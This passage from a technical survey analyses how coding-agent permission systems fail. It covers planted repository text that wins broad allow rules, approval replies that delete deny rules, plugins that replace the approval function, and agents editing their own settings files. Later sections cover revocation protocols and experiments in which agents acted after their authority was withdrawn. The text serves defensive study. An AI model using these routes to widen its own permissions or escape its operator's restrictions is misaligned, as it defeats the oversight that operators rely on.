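| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 of 9 | 0 |
| All | 58 of 100 | 47 of 58 | 33 |

The last column best measures the danger from stored rules. In the other 14 successes, the agent used actions it was already allowed to take, so some of them might have happened even if the user had refused. All three successes with Sonnet 5 were among these 14. That model often finished the task another way and skipped the attacker's step.

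The second result depends entirely on the user's approval, which the researchers did not measure. If a is the probability that a user approves the rule, the chance that an attack of this kind succeeds from start to finish is roughly

0.58 × a × 0.81 ≈ 0.47a.

Anthropic's figures suggest that a could be high. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, most of which are presumably harmless. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. If people approved the planted rules as readily as these testers approved dangerous commands, a would be 0.86 and about 40% of the attacks would succeed. This is only an illustration, because the testers were not working on their own projects and a request for a reusable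 rule may look more or less alarming than a dangerous command. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing most prompts with its own automatic classifier.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Auto mode ignores saved rules that are broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as a rule allowing all Python commands. Many of the rules that Yang, Zhang and colleagues sought from Claude Code were this broad, so auto mode would probably have blocked part of the attack, though they did not test it. The rules remain in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

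A proposed rule can also be too broad because of how the harness words it. Codex tended to offer a rule for a whole program after the agent had used that program in several different ways, while the scope of Claude Code's rule depended on details of how the agent had typed the command. Neither method bases the rule's scope on what the task needs. Claude Code shows the user the pattern it will save, but the user would need to know the program well to judge everything the pattern permits.

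A filter for suspicious instructions might not help much either. In a small test, Haiku 4.5 was given the permission in advance, and the repository presented the harmful step in different ways. The agent took the step in one of six runs when the text told it to or explained why the step mattered, and in all six when a later part of the project needed the result.

### Replies that delete rules

The answers discussed so far could only add an allow rule, but in Claude Code the answer to a prompt can also remove a deny rule. Developers sometimes let security plugins, approval services and phone apps answer prompts for them, particularly during long sessions. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examines what these tools can do with their answers.

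A reply to a permission request can include rule changes as well as a yes or no, so that someone answering from a phone can also choose "always allow". Claude Code's filter checked changes that added or replaced allow rules and let all others through. An approval service could therefore approve a harmless command and, in the same reply, delete the rule that stopped the agent from reading the project's passwords.

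Fei and colleagues tried this through a relay to a remote service, a plugin and several other routes. On every route, the agent read the protected file in all six runs after a reply that deleted the rule, and in none after a plain approval. When two Claude models chose their own actions, they read the file in 24 of 24 runs after the rule was deleted and in 0 of 24 after a plain approval. The agent could still read the file in later sessions, after the service had disconnected.

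Claude Code's documentation says that an answer cannot override a deny rule, and no individual decision did so. But by the time the agent asked for the file, no deny rule remained. Claude Code had become a confused deputy, because the service had no access to the user's settings and Claude Code edited them on its behalf. The sandbox did not help because it takes its limits from the same rules. The settings file did not record who had made the change, so a deletion by the service looked the same as one by the user.

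This attack is harder to attempt than planting text in a repository, because the attacker must control something that the user already trusts to answer prompts. Of 70 tools that relay Claude Code's prompts, five passed on deletions of deny rules, including Anthropic's own Remote Control, while 37 passed on only a yes or no. The attack still worked on version 2.1.327, the latest when Fei and colleagues wrote. Until Anthropic changes this, an operator can keep deny rules in administrator-managed settings, which no reply can alter. The protected file stayed unread in all six runs with the rules stored there.

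Even an honest "always" can defeat a deny rule in some agents, depending on which rule takes priority when two of them match.

| Agent | How it treats a saved "always" | Does an existing deny rule hold? |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code's Copilot agent | Checks deny rules first | Yes |
| Codex | Applies the strictest matching rule | Yes, but the saved rule can let commands leave the sandbox |
| opencode 1.19 | Applies the last matching rule | No |
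| Gemini CLI | Gives the saved rule a priority of 950 out of 999 | Only if the deny rule's priority is at least 950 |

If a user of opencode answers "always" to a request to delete one log file, opencode saves a rule that allows every deletion command, and this rule overrides an earlier ban on deleting whole folders. Fei and colleagues prove that saving answers is safe for the permission check if the saved rule never outranks a deny rule or if it covers only the exact command that the user saw. They used this and similar results to predict which of thirteen designs in ten systems would preserve the operator's restrictions, and all the predictions were right. They had written down five of the predictions before running the systems.

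In this test, Codex's permission check kept refusing the command the operator had forbidden, even after a reply that saved a rule for Python. But the next Python command ran outside the sandbox and sent a project file to another machine in all six runs. A designer therefore has to consider every part of the software that reads a rule, not only the part that answers prompts.

### Agents that can reach their own settings

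A more direct flaw arises when the agent can change the files or services that hold its approval settings, because it can then gain permissions without anyone sending a special reply or approving a new rule.

DeepSeek Harness, a framework for running agents, lets the model write a plugin and switch it on during a task. The harness restricts what plugins can reach, but it gave them access to the live service that decides approval requests. Fei and colleagues found that a two-statement plugin could replace the function that made these decisions. The harness then granted a request for full access that it had previously refused, and it still granted the request after the plugin had stopped. They tested a fix that lets plugins use the approval service but not change it. With the fix, the harness continued to refuse the request and a benign plugin kept working. They also mention a separate flaw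 in the same product, CVE-2026-82533, that let an agent leave its sandbox through an unprotected control interface.

Claude Code stores its permission rules in ordinary files. Anthropic lists the folder that holds them as a protected path, but the mode that skips all prompts also skips the prompt for writing there. Shell commands can also edit the files. Fei and colleagues replaced an approved command with one that deleted a deny rule from the settings file. Without the sandbox, the agent then read the file that the rule had protected in all six runs. It did not read the file in any run with the strict sandbox, which prevents shell commands from writing to the settings.

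An attacker who had obtained a broad allow rule might use it to remove the deny rules. For example, a saved rule for Python also matches a Python program that edits the settings file. The harness cannot determine what a program will do from the opening words of the command, so the sandbox, or file permissions that the agent's account cannot change, would have to prevent the edit.

### The access matrix

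In all these cases, the initial permissions were acceptable and a later step made them unacceptable. An operator would want to know in advance whether any series of steps could lead to a forbidden permission. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies this question for multi-user computers.

In their access matrix, each row is a subject (such as a running program), each column is an object (such as a file), and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. In one example, a program named Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and then lets another program, Joe, run Code and read Data.

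| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

The table changes only through a fixed list of commands, each of which may first check that certain rights are present. Sam used this one:

confer_read(x, y, f): if x owns f, add "read" to the cell for y and f.

Suppose the system also has a third program, Ann, and Sam does nothing more. Joe cannot give Ann the right to read Data, because Joe does not own it. Now add a second command, which Amthor (2017), in *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models*, uses as an example:

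delegate_read(x, y, f): if x can read f, add "read" to the cell for y and f.

Joe can now pass the right to Ann, and Ann can pass it to anyone else. The table of rights is the same in both systems, so an operator who reviewed only the current permissions would see no difference. Similarly, a list of a coding agent's saved rules doesn't show how the agent, its plugins and its user can add new ones.

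In the paper's terms, a right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not contain it. Many leaks are intended, as when Sam shares a file. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest leaving out the subjects that the owner trusts and checking whether the others could spread the right on their own.

### Why no general procedure exists

With two commands and three programs, the answer is easy to work out by hand. Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can find it for every system. Their proof shows that the table can be used to simulate any computer program.

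The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols along a tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which records the order of the squares. If a square contains the symbol X, its subject has a right named X over itself. The subject at the machine's current position also has a right that stands for the machine's internal state. Each move the machine can make has a command that checks for the current symbol and state, deletes them and adds the new ones. When the machine moves beyond the used part of the tape, a command creates another subject.

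The right that stands for the machine's final state enters the table only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any given program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Rules that only add and delete entries in a table are enough to cause this difficulty, even without language models or unpredictable users.

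### Systems simple enough to check

The question is still decidable for some restricted systems, such as those in which each command makes only one change to the table. Harrison and colleagues gave a procedure for these systems, but their own example is not one of them, because creating a file takes two changes (adding the file and recording its owner). Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found that the proof wrongly assumed that commands that delete things could be ignored. They corrected the proof, and the result still holds.

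Another restriction is to forbid new subjects and objects. The table then has a finite number of possible states, so a computer could in principle examine them all, but this may take far too long. With five agents, ten resources and three kinds of right, each of the 5 × 10 × 3 = 150 possible rights is either present or absent, so the table has 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, possible states. Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem remains very hard in general even with this restriction. Capping the number of agents and tools therefore makes the question answerable in theory, but the answer may not come soon enough to help an operator.

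In *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in a modern American standard that bases access on the attributes of users and resources. They proved that the safety question is decidable but coNP-complete when the set of possible users and resources is fixed and each command makes one change, so no known method is fast in every case. Their method is much faster than trying every possibility, but it can still take exponential time when a policy contains many attributes that exclude one another, such as preparing a payment and authorising it. Security policies often include such attributes.

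Some restricted systems are easy to check. One is the take-grant model, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder published in the same year as the general theorem. Subjects in this model can change rights only by taking them from others, granting their own, creating new objects or giving up rights. The chapter *Foundational Results* in the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science* explains that answering the model's safety question takes time proportional to the size of the system. The take-grant and general models can describe the same starting permissions, so the difference in difficulty comes from their rules for changing those permissions.

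For systems outside these classes, an operator can search for leaks. Amthor describes a program that looks for sequences of commands in which each command supplies a right that the next one needs. If the program finds a leak, the operator learns which steps to block, but the system may still be unsafe if it finds none.

### Limiting how permissions change

An agent's designer can usually choose its commands more easily than predict what every sequence of them might do. If none of those commands can add the right to send data to new servers, the agent cannot acquire that right however long it runs.

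Fei and colleagues apply the same idea to replies that carry changes. Let D(R) be the set of actions that the rules R forbid, counting every check and sandbox that reads them. The harness accepts an update u only if

D(u(R)) ⊇ D(R),

that is, if everything forbidden before the update is still forbidden after it. If R₀ is the operator's original policy, it follows by induction that D(Rₜ) ⊇ D(R₀) after any number of updates. The harness examines one update at a time and never has to guess what will come next.

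However, a plugin can get around a poorly chosen condition. Suppose the harness lets a plugin lift a ban only when no one else's rule currently forbids the action. The plugin can add a copy of the operator's ban, delete the original and then delete its copy. Adding the copy lifts no ban, deleting the original leaves the copy in force, and when the plugin deletes the copy, no one else's rule forbids the action. Each step passes the check, but together they remove the operator's ban. To prevent this, the harness can record who wrote each rule and let each party delete only its own.

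In simulations of 20,000 random runs, the filters that met the researchers' conditions kept all of the operator's restrictions. Claude Code's actual behaviour dropped at least one restriction in more than half the runs. A filter that protected only the deny rules dropped at least one in more than a third, because added allow rules could widen the sandbox. The fix would also cause little disruption, since only two of 2,227 plugins from Anthropic's marketplace sent any policy updates.

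This condition would not have stopped the attack through planted repository text. When a user approves a rule for a program that downloads files, every forbidden action stays forbidden, but the agent no longer has to ask before taking actions the rule covers. Fei and colleagues describe a stricter condition, under which no update may move an action from "ask" to "allow" in later sessions. It would stop an outside service from saving such a rule, but a harness normally has to accept a rule that the user personally approves, as happens in the repository attack.

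Designers can still limit what a mistaken approval can change. They can save approval for only the exact command, let approvals expire with the session, or, as in CapScope, set an upper limit on the agent's permissions before it opens any of the project's files. Each option leads to more approval requests or more unfinished tasks. A developer who maintains the online shop's website might reasonably let the agent save rules for running tests but require approval every time it runs a program that can contact other machines.

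### Can anyone estimate the risk in advance?

In their December 2025 survey, *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions*, Shi, Du and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour is undecidable and that its risk therefore cannot be quantified beforehand. This is a much stronger claim than the 1976 paper makes.

Their proof uses an agent instructed to simulate a program and delete the whole system if that program finishes. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent is safe could also tell whether any program finishes, which is impossible, so no perfect checker exists. The proof holds for agents with unlimited time and memory. A real agent has limited time and memory, so its behaviour is decidable in principle. In practice, there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, and this would be true even if the theorem were false.

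The proof also does not show that an operator must predict the agent to control it. If a policy engine refuses every command that deletes the system, the imagined agent cannot carry out its threat, and the operator does not need to know whether the program finishes. The rule must cover every way of deleting the system, and the agent must be unable to change the rule. Both are hard, as the cases above illustrate, but neither requires solving Turing's problem.

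The argument is weakest where it moves from undecidability to risk. Risk usually depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and people estimate both for systems whose behaviour they cannot predict exactly. An operator can also cap the harm directly. If software limits the shop's refunds to $500 a day, fraudulent refunds cannot cost more than that, whatever the agent does.

Anthropic reports that an outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against Claude Code in auto mode, and that none succeeded with the newer models. When n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so this result suggests a rate below 3/720, or about 0.4%. But the 720 attempts were ten repeats of 72 scenarios. If the repeats added no information, the limit would be 3/72, or about 4%. Neither figure applies to an attacker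 who designs attacks specifically for auto mode, since the test attacks targeted an older model.

Shi, Du and colleagues themselves go on to propose a numerical rule, in which an agent may act only if

trust / risk ≥ θ.

Here trust depends on the agent's information and intentions, risk depends on how destructive the permitted action could be, and θ is a safety threshold. The paper proposes doing this calculation when the agent acts, which is consistent with the doubts it raises about fixed permissions. But an operator could quantify at least part of the risk before the agent starts, by rating how destructive most actions could be.

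They are right that a check of one step can miss a harmful sequence, such as the plugin copying and deleting the operator's ban. Fei and colleagues' condition prevents that sequence without predicting it, because it protects the operator's rules at every step. But estimates of likelihood can become outdated when permissions change. If the user saves a rule on Tuesday that allows Python, the failure rate the operator measured on Monday describes an agent with fewer permissions.

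## Withdrawing authority while work is under way

Users may also change their minds after an agent has passed the work on. For example, the manager of the online shop might approve a $500 payment to a supplier and then cancel it.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The manager approves the payment |
| 10:01 | The supervisor agent starts a subagent to make it |
| 10:02 | The subagent places the payment in the payment service's queue, to run at 10:30 |
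| 10:05 | The manager cancels, and the supervisor replies that the task is cancelled |
| 10:06 | The subagent's process ends, and the operator revokes the login it used |
| 10:30 | The queue runs and the money leaves the account |

The operator had cancelled the supervisor's task by 10:05 and the subagent and its login by 10:06. The payment was never cancelled, because the payment service had accepted the instruction at 10:02 and did not check the approval again. In the notation of S(t), the operator had changed the agents A and the permissions P, while the payment waited in a channel, which belongs to C. The manager wanted the money to stay in the account, but nobody could promise that until the payment service was ready to refuse the instruction.

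### Cancellation in agent frameworks

The same gap exists inside a single program. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks with small programs that used no language model, so any failure came from the framework. One program cancelled a run while a tool was working on a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest. In all five Python frameworks, the program was notified of the cancellation, but the tool's action still took effect afterwards. In three of them, the same tool stopped cleanly when it was in a form that Python can interrupt. In LangGraph.js, the JavaScript framework, the action took effect even when the tool was in an interruptible form.

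Time limits gave more varied results. In LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft Agent Framework, the caller received a timeout, but the action still happened. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had finished. OpenAI's Agents SDK rejected a time limit on a tool that it could not interrupt, which shows that a framework can avoid offering limits it cannot enforce.

A pause for approval can also stop less than the user expects. If an agent requests two actions in one step and only one needs approval, the other runs during the pause in all five frameworks that ask for approval beforehand. Khan ran 1,000 random workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, and none of the 694 scheduled for later did. When live models chose the actions, some ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, on tasks Khan wrote to make this possible.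 On more natural customer service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the problem did not arise.

Khan proposes that every action pass through a gate outside the framework, which refuses further actions from a cancelled run. In the tests, the gate blocked every failure and added about 1 ms per write. But it controls only what passes through it. A gate between the subagent and the payment service would have let the payment into the queue at 10:02, because the manager didn't cancel until three minutes later.

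### Quiescence

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) starts from a case much like the shop's, in which a controller observes a successful cancellation, a revoked token and a finished process while a queue still holds the work. All three observations are true, but none of them rules out remaining work.

| Observation | What it establishes | What can still happen |
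|---|---|---|
| A task confirms cancellation | The task accepted or attempted a change of status | Its subagents, messages and prepared payments can take effect |
| A process ends | That process has stopped | Other services can finish work it gave them |
| An issuer revokes a token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Other tokens derived from it may work, and so may requests already accepted |
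| One service has no work left | That service is clear | A message may be on its way from another service |

Zhu and Wang call a withdrawn grant quiescent when nothing descended from it can still cause a new protected action. A protected action is one that passes through a service which can refuse it, such as a payment. At some moment b_p, each such service p starts refusing everything that relies on the withdrawn grant. They call this a fence. If k is any action that p accepted under the grant, quiescence requires

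k comes before b_p, and k has a receipt,

for every such action at every service. Everything else that could carry the grant's authority, including tasks, tokens, timers and queue entries, must have ended, lost its power to act or moved to a different valid approval. Each service compares k with b_p in its own log, so the services do not need a common clock.

Suppose the payment service's fence takes effect at 10:07. The queued payment then fails when it runs at 10:30. If the queue had run at 10:06, the payment would have gone through despite the manager's earlier cancellation, and the service would have issued a receipt. The cancellation therefore takes effect at a different time in each service, and the manager can rely on it only after the last service has reported. Even then, it only rules out further payments, and the manager can check the receipts to see whether one has already gone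 through.

### The protocol

The protocol has six steps.

1. **Cut.** A permanent ledger retires the grant and freezes a list of the services involved and of all messages sent under the grant. From then on, nobody can issue or delegate new authority from it.
2. **Trace.** Software finds every piece of work that currently relies on the grant.
3. **Fence.** Each service starts refusing actions that rely on the grant.
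4. **Account for transfers.** Each message between services has a unique identifier and must end as accepted, refused or expired.
5. **Report.** Each service signs a statement of its fence, its remaining work and the actions it accepted before the fence.
6. **Combine.** A verifier compares the reports and returns one of three verdicts: quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate.

Tracing authority is difficult when agents share work. Suppose a subagent holds approval A from the manager and approval B from the finance director. If either approval is enough for a payment, the ledger records {A} and {B} as alternatives. If the payment needs both, the ledger records {A, B}. When the manager withdraws A, a payment that needs only one approval can continue, but only after software has switched it to B for exactly the same operation. A payment that needs both has to stop. A simpler system that stopped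 everything below A would end legitimate work, and one that left the shared subagent alone would let it keep acting on A after the withdrawal.

For the transfers, the verifier checks that

messages sent = messages on the frozen list = messages settled,

identifier by identifier. Comparing totals would not be enough, because a lost message and a duplicate would cancel out. The check is necessary because two services can both truthfully report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them.

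### What the proof assumes and what the tests cover

Zhu and Wang prove that, under nine assumptions, the verifier never declares a grant quiescent when it isn't. They need two more to prove that the process eventually finishes. They assume, among other things, that the ledger never loses or reverses an entry, that every piece of work records which approval it relies on, that every protected action passes through a service that enforces the fence, and that the list of services and channels is complete.

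That last condition is the hardest to meet in a dynamic agent system. The OpenAI agents that communicated through a package repository used channels nobody had listed, so a verifier would not have known to ask about them. The fence also blocks only actions that rely on the withdrawn grant. A subagent whose copied memory contains a stale instruction could still carry out that instruction under another permission.

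To test the protocol, Zhu and Wang cancelled a worker process that had an action ready, waited for the process to confirm the cancellation, and then let it submit the action anyway. With cancellation alone, the action went through in both cases. It also went through when they cut the grant without adding a fence. With both the cut and the fence, the service refused the action in both cases, and it did so again after a restart and when another process was using outdated records. All 17 cases in the full set ended as expected. A separately written checker produced the same 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

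This is good evidence that the fence stops the late action and that the cut alone does not. Everything ran on a local ledger with harmless stand-ins for payments, so the results don't show whether real services can provide a fence.

### Checking the approval at the last moment

A service can also check the approval again when it makes an action final. Santos-Grueiro (2026) calls this commit-time authorization in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*. With this check, the shop's payment service would refuse to pay at 10:30 because the manager had withdrawn the approval, and nobody would have to find the queue first.

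The check covers more than whether the approval still stands. The facts behind it must be current, any earlier steps it depends on must be complete, the action must match exactly what the user approved, and the agent must still be allowed to act by that route. One approval has to meet all of these conditions:

∃J ∀c: approval J meets condition c.

A careless program might test the weaker statement

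∀c ∃J: approval J meets condition c,

which lets different approvals meet different conditions. Suppose the manager approves an invoice for $500, the supplier changes it to $700, and the manager approves the new version but then withdraws that second approval. The first approval is still live and the second matches the current invoice, so the weaker test passes, although no live approval covers $700.

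Published security flaws suggest that mismatches between approval and action are common even when no approval is withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 fixed flaws from Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which an approval did not cover what the software did. In 12, nothing had changed between the approval and the action, but the user had, for example, seen a command without its hidden arguments. In the other five, the approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of a script. Thirteen of the 17 flaws come from OpenClaw, so the proportions may not hold for other products.

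### Would the agent notice by itself?

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents stop when they lose authority partway through a task. The agents' instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent had begun, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. In some runs the agent received no signal, in others it received a notice, and in others it could use a tool to check the current status. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36, in which the agent completed the task without authority on a service that did not check for it.

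| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because Anthropic's filters blocked some of its requests. The three stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice. The status tool helped mainly when the agent used it. After the change, GPT-5.6 Sol used it in 34 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in only 12. Most of Qwen's failures after a notice happened because it had sent the final write together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it.

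LangChain, a widely used framework, runs a user-approved action without rereading the approval or the data behind it, so the model has no opportunity to detect a change. In 23 runs where something relevant changed, LangChain made 28 writes without authority. With the commit-time check, the service refused all 28 writes in matching runs.

In another experiment, agents fixed bugs and published the code, but lost permission to publish to the live version without being told. GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models published there in all 12 runs without the check and in none of the 12 with it. The code passed its tests every time, so a score based on the finished work would have counted the unauthorised releases as successes. After the refusal, the agents published to a separate test version in 11 of the 12 runs, as their instructions allowed. The lack of unauthorised releases with the check is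 unsurprising, because the service refuses exactly what the experiment counts as unauthorised. The switch to the test version is more informative, because it shows that a refusal need not end the task.

### When two services share the decision

The check is simplest when one service holds both the approval and the thing to be changed, because it can read the approval and make the change in a single indivisible step. The shop's approvals and payments are in different services, so the manager may withdraw an approval after the payment service has confirmed it is valid but before the money moves. This is again a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, though a much shorter one.

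Santos-Grueiro handles it with a reservation, a single-use pass for one exact action that expires after a set time. The approval service issues the pass, and the payment service uses it up in the same step as it pays. A pass that is already out survives a withdrawal until it expires. If it lasts for τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the payment can happen at most

τ + 2ε

after the approval service issues it. With a ten-second pass, a cancellation could therefore arrive almost ten seconds before the payment and still fail to stop it. In the timeline, the payment service should ask for the pass at 10:30. A pass issued at 10:02 would have to last 28 minutes, and the manager's cancellation at 10:05 would do nothing.

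### Counting the uses of an approval

Authority should also end when the agent has used it up, even if nobody withdraws it. Suppose the $500 transfer succeeds but the confirmation is lost. The agent tries again, and the approval service issues a new single-use token. The supplier receives $1,000, although the agent has used each token only once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this semantic replay and proposes a system, CapLease, to prevent it.

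CapLease counts uses of the user's approval, which it records as

α = (σ, e, b).

Here σ identifies the user, the operation with all its details, and the operation's target. The particular confirmation the user gave is e, and b is the number of times the agent may act on it. The ledger keeps only one record for each pair (σ, e), so a second request from the agent matches the existing record and adds no new allowance. If the manager wants to pay the supplier twice, the agent needs a second confirmation or a record with b = 2.

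Each permitted use goes through three states:

Issued → Prepared → Committed.

Only one worker can move a use from Issued to Prepared, and that step creates a key that is sent with the payment. If the agent crashes or gets no reply, it retries with the same key, and the payment service returns the earlier result without paying again. A cancellation works only while the use is still Issued. In the timeline, the subagent would have moved the use to Prepared at 10:02 to send the payment to the queue, so CapLease would have prevented a second payment but not the first.

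Xu and colleagues tested how often agents repeat a request when the outcome of an action is uncertain. They gave three families of models 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome and ran each combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a delegation or restart. A system that tracked only tokens issued a new token for every repeated request.

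CapLease allowed none of these repeats to take effect. It also produced no duplicates in 12,000 tests in which the researchers killed and restarted the process at different points. Its three steps took 0.92 ms on average. An ordinary server that kept the same records did equally well, so preventing the second payment depends much more on keeping a lasting record of the approval than on the design of the token.

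The software also has to recognise when two differently worded requests would do the same thing. With rules written for each tool, it missed 0.9% of equivalent requests, down from 13.9%. Errors in the system's own information do far more damage. When Xu and colleagues falsely labelled as read-only some tools that make changes, 97% of 9,584 test cases ended in an unsafe action.

### How late a cancellation can arrive

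These methods give the manager different amounts of time to stop the payment.

| Method | The cancellation must take effect before | In the timeline |
|---|---|---|
| CapLease | The ledger marks the use as Prepared | 10:02 |
| Reservation | The approval service issues the pass | Just before 10:30, if the payment service asks for it then |
| Commit-time check in one service | The service makes the payment | 10:30 |
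| Quiescence protocol | The payment service puts up its fence, which must happen before it pays | 10:30, less the time to install the fence |

An operator can combine commit-time checks with the quiescence protocol. The payment service could check the approval at 10:30 and count its uses, while the manager uses the protocol to find out whether any other service still has work under the same grant. Zhu and Wang treat commit-time checks as a natural way for individual services to meet their part of the protocol.

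### What stays out of reach

None of these methods can recall a sent email. If the shop's reply agent has already written to the supplier, the quiescence protocol can only record the email as an action that came before the fence. Zhu and Wang treat any compensation, such as a correction or a refund, as a new action that needs its own authority. Santos-Grueiro likewise excludes information that an agent has already disclosed. An operator can hold outgoing mail for a few minutes, but this only delays the point after which it cannot be recalled.

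The methods also need support from the service that carries out the action. If the payment service does not recognise CapLease's key, a retry can pay twice even if the ledger is correct. If the service has another entry point that skips the commit-time check, an agent can use it. If the service offers neither a fence nor a full list of its pending work, the quiescence verdict remains "indeterminate". Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can do better in general, because two histories can look identical from outside the service when only one still has a payment pending.

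Existing standards provide less than this. Under MCP and A2A, a protocol agents use to delegate tasks to one another, cancelling a task sends a request that the other side tries to carry out. A successful reply does not guarantee that all the work started under the task has stopped.

### Delay and lost connections

The checks take little time. Santos-Grueiro's program took 0.17 to 0.63 ms longer at the approval step than a direct check of the same rules. It added less than 1 ms on average to a complete process that took 47 to 57 ms.

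Short-lived passes may expire before anyone uses them. When sixteen workers shared one program on a desktop computer, almost no pass with a life of 100 ms led to a completed action, since the typical delay between issue and use was 342 ms. With a separate process for each worker on cloud machines, over 95% of actions finished in time. When sixteen workers tried to change the same record, only one in sixteen succeeded, however long the passes lasted. The first change made the other fifteen approvals out of date, so rejecting those approvals was correct, but the agents would have had to obtain new ones.

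The harder case is an authority service that nobody can reach. With a commit-time check, the payment service cannot confirm the approval and must refuse to pay. Suppose both services work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. A payment that needs both is possible

0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.8%

of the time, which roughly doubles the expected downtime from 43 to 86 minutes a month.

A lost connection has the opposite effect on the quiescence protocol, because payments under the old grant are still accepted until the cut reaches the payment service and the service puts up its fence. The verifier will not declare the grant quiescent meanwhile, so the manager gets no false assurance, but the money can still leave. Passes with an expiry date fall between the two. The shop could keep paying during a short outage with passes it already held, and a withdrawal would take effect at the latest when they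 ran out. τ therefore sets both how long the shop can keep paying during an outage and how long a cancelled payment stays possible. Santos-Grueiro did not test outages of the approval service, and I know of no figure for how agents behave during one.

### Revocation in current frameworks

Most developers would have to add all of this themselves. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) checked four widely used products against eight requirements for safe delegation. These include tracing each agent's authority back to a person, narrowing it at every handover, and making a withdrawal reach every point that enforces permissions. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight by default. MCP's authorisation rules partly met some of them, but the paper gives them partial credit for withdrawal in one table and none in another.

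Dantuluri and Sundi ran a test on LangGraph, but only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the specification of MCP. None of the three frameworks claims to be a permission system, so the result shows what developers get if they add nothing. It is weak evidence of how many deployed systems lack these controls.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker that gives each subagent a narrower, short-lived token and checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised subagent could perform 1.5 actions on average with the broker and all 8,100 without it. This difference is largely due to the set-up, because the subagent received only the actions for its task when the broker was used and inherited a login that covered everything when it was not. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

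### Agents that nobody withdrew

Every method so far depends on someone cancelling a task or at least setting limits on an approval, and often nobody does either. Arrakis Security, which sells security for agents, examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in the previous 60 days but still had their credentials and connections. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, says nobody removes them because in most companies nobody owns them.

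The vendor drew these figures from its own customers, who may not resemble other companies, and it benefits if the problem looks large. The 60-day limit also includes agents that are working as intended, such as one that prepares a quarterly report. A 180-day limit avoids most of these cases, and 44% of the agents had not run for that long.

An idle agent is dangerous mainly if someone else can start it. About a quarter of the dormant agents would start when an outsider sent an unsigned request to a certain web address. If "dormant" means idle for 60 days, that is roughly one in five of all enabled agents (0.76 × 0.25). Such an agent would run with whatever access it had when its last user stopped using it, including any permissions it had gained while working. Separately, 19% used keys that never expired and were stored in the agent's own configuration.

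Expiry dates suit these agents better than a revocation protocol because they take effect even if everyone has forgotten the agent. An operator could let each agent's access lapse unless a named owner renews it or the agent has run recently. A 60-day limit would break the quarterly report, but a 180-day limit would not, and according to Arrakis's figures it would still have removed access from 44% of the agents.

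## Checking actions instead of messages

Expiry dates and revocation limit how long an agent can act. Unlike the graph-based detectors, a policy engine can also check each action as the agent takes it, whichever channel the request came through.

### A request in CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. That model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes the tool calls and their order. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text such as emails and web pages and returns the values the program needs. The software that runs the program records where each value came from, and a policy engine checks the values and their origins before every tool call. Researchers call this kind of tracking information-flow control.

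Suppose the shop's manager asks for a refund on order 1042 in the amount on the supplier's credit note, and for a confirmation to the customer. The order cost $60 and the credit note is for $30.

| Step in the program | Origin of the values | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Look up order 1042 | The manager's request | The agent may read orders |
| Fetch the supplier's email about it | The manager's request | The agent may read this mailbox |
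| Extract the amount | The supplier's email | None, because this model cannot act |
| Refund the amount to the customer's card | Card from the order records, amount from the email | The card must come from the order records, and the amount cannot exceed the order's price |
| Email the customer | Address from the order records | The address must come from the order records |

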